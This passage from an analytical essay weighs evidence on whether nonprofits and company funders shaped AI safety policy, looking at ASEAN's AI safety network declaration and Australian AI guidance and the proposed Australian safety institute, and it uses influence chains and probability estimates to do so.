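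There is no direct evidence that Google's money changed these conclusions. A funder is more likely to affect which questions researchers choose. Researchers with a grant to study whether teachers are ready for AI may never check whether the products are suitable for classrooms. It would help to know what the foundation proposed to study before it received the money, and whether researchers without company funding would draw the same conclusions from the data.

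The Tech for Good Institute in Singapore started with money from Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. In December 2025 it republished an article by two Malaysian researchers, Yeoh and Tan. *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* argues that a united ASEAN would negotiate better with big technology companies. The copy published by Tan's employer, Khazanah Research Institute, makes the argument in almost the same words, so the Tech for Good Institute didn't soften it. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show which articles the Tech for Good Institute turns down.

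### Telling influence from presence

A nonprofit's annual report usually counts events, participants and meetings with officials. These show that the group was present. To show influence, it helps to follow a chain of five steps. Suppose a group wants Indonesian ministries to buy only chatbots that are safe in Javanese:

| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The group publishes a Javanese safety test | The test itself |
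| Access | Procurement officials meet the group | Meeting records |
| Changed text | A draft tender gains a Javanese requirement | Drafts from before and after the meeting |
| Adopted policy | The ministry issues the tender | The final document |
| Changed practice | The supplier fixes the failures | New test results |

Most efforts fail before they change practice. If half of the remaining efforts pass each of the four steps after the first, only about 6% change practice. A group that holds many events but has little influence is therefore normal and not necessarily badly run.

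Even a complete chain isn't enough to show influence, because the ministry might have added the requirement anyway. A group's influence is the probability of the result with its work minus the probability without it. If the requirement had a 90% chance of being added without the group and a 95% chance with it, the group added only five percentage points, even if it attended every meeting.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a civil-society group, so its influence has to be inferred. The group must have acted before the decision. Confirmation that it mattered, from an official who has no reason to flatter it, can also be evidence. The strongest evidence is a distinctive idea or phrase that appears in the group's proposal and then in the official text.

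If you think there is a 20% chance that a group influenced a law, finding an unusual clause from its submission in the final text should raise your estimate. If such a match had a 60% chance of appearing with influence and a 5% chance without it, your estimate should rise to 75%. Many claims of influence rest on weaker matches, such as both texts calling for "transparency". That match might have a 90% chance of appearing with influence and an 80% chance without it, in which case your estimate should rise only to 22%.

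### Whether civil society brought about ASEAN AI SAFE

The main events happened in this order:

- **September 2024:** AISA starts the roundtables behind its study.
- **January 2025:** Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announces that his country will lead a declaration on the network, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks to lead Asean digital space* (2025) reports. ASEAN's digital ministers endorse the project.
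- **February 2025:** A Malaysian think tank responds with a plan to build the network in phases, in ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025). The government seeks consultants for its feasibility study.
- **June 2025:** Yeoh and Tan first publish their article, which describes the network as a project already under way.
- **August 2025:** ASEAN's secretary-general says that members are drafting the declaration for October (Kao (2025), in *Special Address*). AISA and Brookings publish their study.
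- **October 2025:** ASEAN's leaders adopt the declaration.

Malaysia can't have got the idea from the articles or the AISA study, because they all came out after Gobind's announcement. Chua and colleagues describe the network as Malaysia's proposal. The two Malaysian researchers were not clearly outsiders. Yeoh worked at the government centre that led the feasibility study, and Tan's institute gets its funding from Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. Their article shows how people close to the project explained it, but it is weak evidence of pressure from civil society.

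The dates don't rule out private advice before January 2025. AISA's roundtables began four months before the announcement, and Tan contributed to AISA's study, so ideas could have passed in either direction between AISA and people close to the Malaysian project. The dates also don't show whether anyone outside government changed the text between January and October.

The February tender left out civil society, but MyDIGITAL's *MYCentre4IR and World Economic Forum Position ASEAN as Global Voice* (2025), a press release from 7 October, includes it among the network's intended partners. So does the declaration, according to CADE. This change in wording is a small clue to possible civil-society influence. A nonprofit may have asked for it, or officials may have used a stock phrase. MyDIGITAL left civil society out again when it listed expected partners after the summit.

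ISIS Malaysia had called for a multistakeholder network in February, and two days later Ee and Kraprayoon urged governments to support public engagement in AI policy. Such requests are common, so their similarity to the declaration is weak evidence of influence. AISA's more distinctive ideas, such as a taskforce that would close unless members renewed it, do not appear in CADE's account of the declaration.

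The same test should apply to companies. In *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, Gonzalez reports that a white paper on sustainable AI was developed in consultation with Microsoft. The paper was announced at a summit in Kuala Lumpur two days after ASEAN adopted the declaration, with a Microsoft executive present. This shows that Microsoft had access to the officials involved, but not that it shaped the network.

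ASEAN would almost certainly have created the network without civil society. Malaysia chaired ASEAN, had made the network one of its priority economic projects and could copy the safety institutes that richer countries had. Nonprofits may have helped get themselves named as partners. The feasibility study, the workshop attendance lists and successive drafts of the declaration would show whether they did more.

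The chain also appears to stop at adopted policy, so even if a nonprofit did influence the declaration, it could not yet claim to have made anyone safer. In August 2025 Kao expected the network to be formally established by early 2026, but it was not established by then.

### A charity's templates in Australian guidance

The clearest case of a nonprofit's work reaching an official text comes from Australia, where the government had asked for the work. Gradient Institute says that in July 2025 the National AI Centre brought it in to help write guidance for businesses. They produced six practices for managing AI and templates for writing a company AI policy, screening new tools and registering them. The government published the guidance in October.

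Some of the templates were based on ones that Gradient had developed for charities, using a Google.org grant. Google's money therefore helped to produce official advice, through a charity that says it keeps its distance from industry interests. A template for listing AI tools seems unlikely to favour Google, but businesses that use the guidance ought to know about the grant.

This is good evidence of changed text and adopted policy, although it comes from Gradient's own account. The evidence of changed practice is much weaker. Gradient counts more than 27,000 interactions with AI guidance materials, but an interaction could be as little as opening a page. Australia already had a voluntary safety standard, so it would probably have published more guidance anyway, though with different wording.

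Gradient's formal submissions are harder to assess. It began arguing for an Australian AI safety institute in July 2023, ten months before the government promised one in Seoul, and made four submissions in all. It therefore passes the test of timing, which AISA's study fails. The government announced the institute in November 2025, with A$30 million over four years. Gradient says the institute's scope is close to what it had proposed, and gives other organisations some of the credit. But Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes by early 2024, so Australian officials already had models to copy. To show what Gradient added, a researcher would have to find a feature of the Australian institute that appears in Gradient's submissions but in neither of those models.
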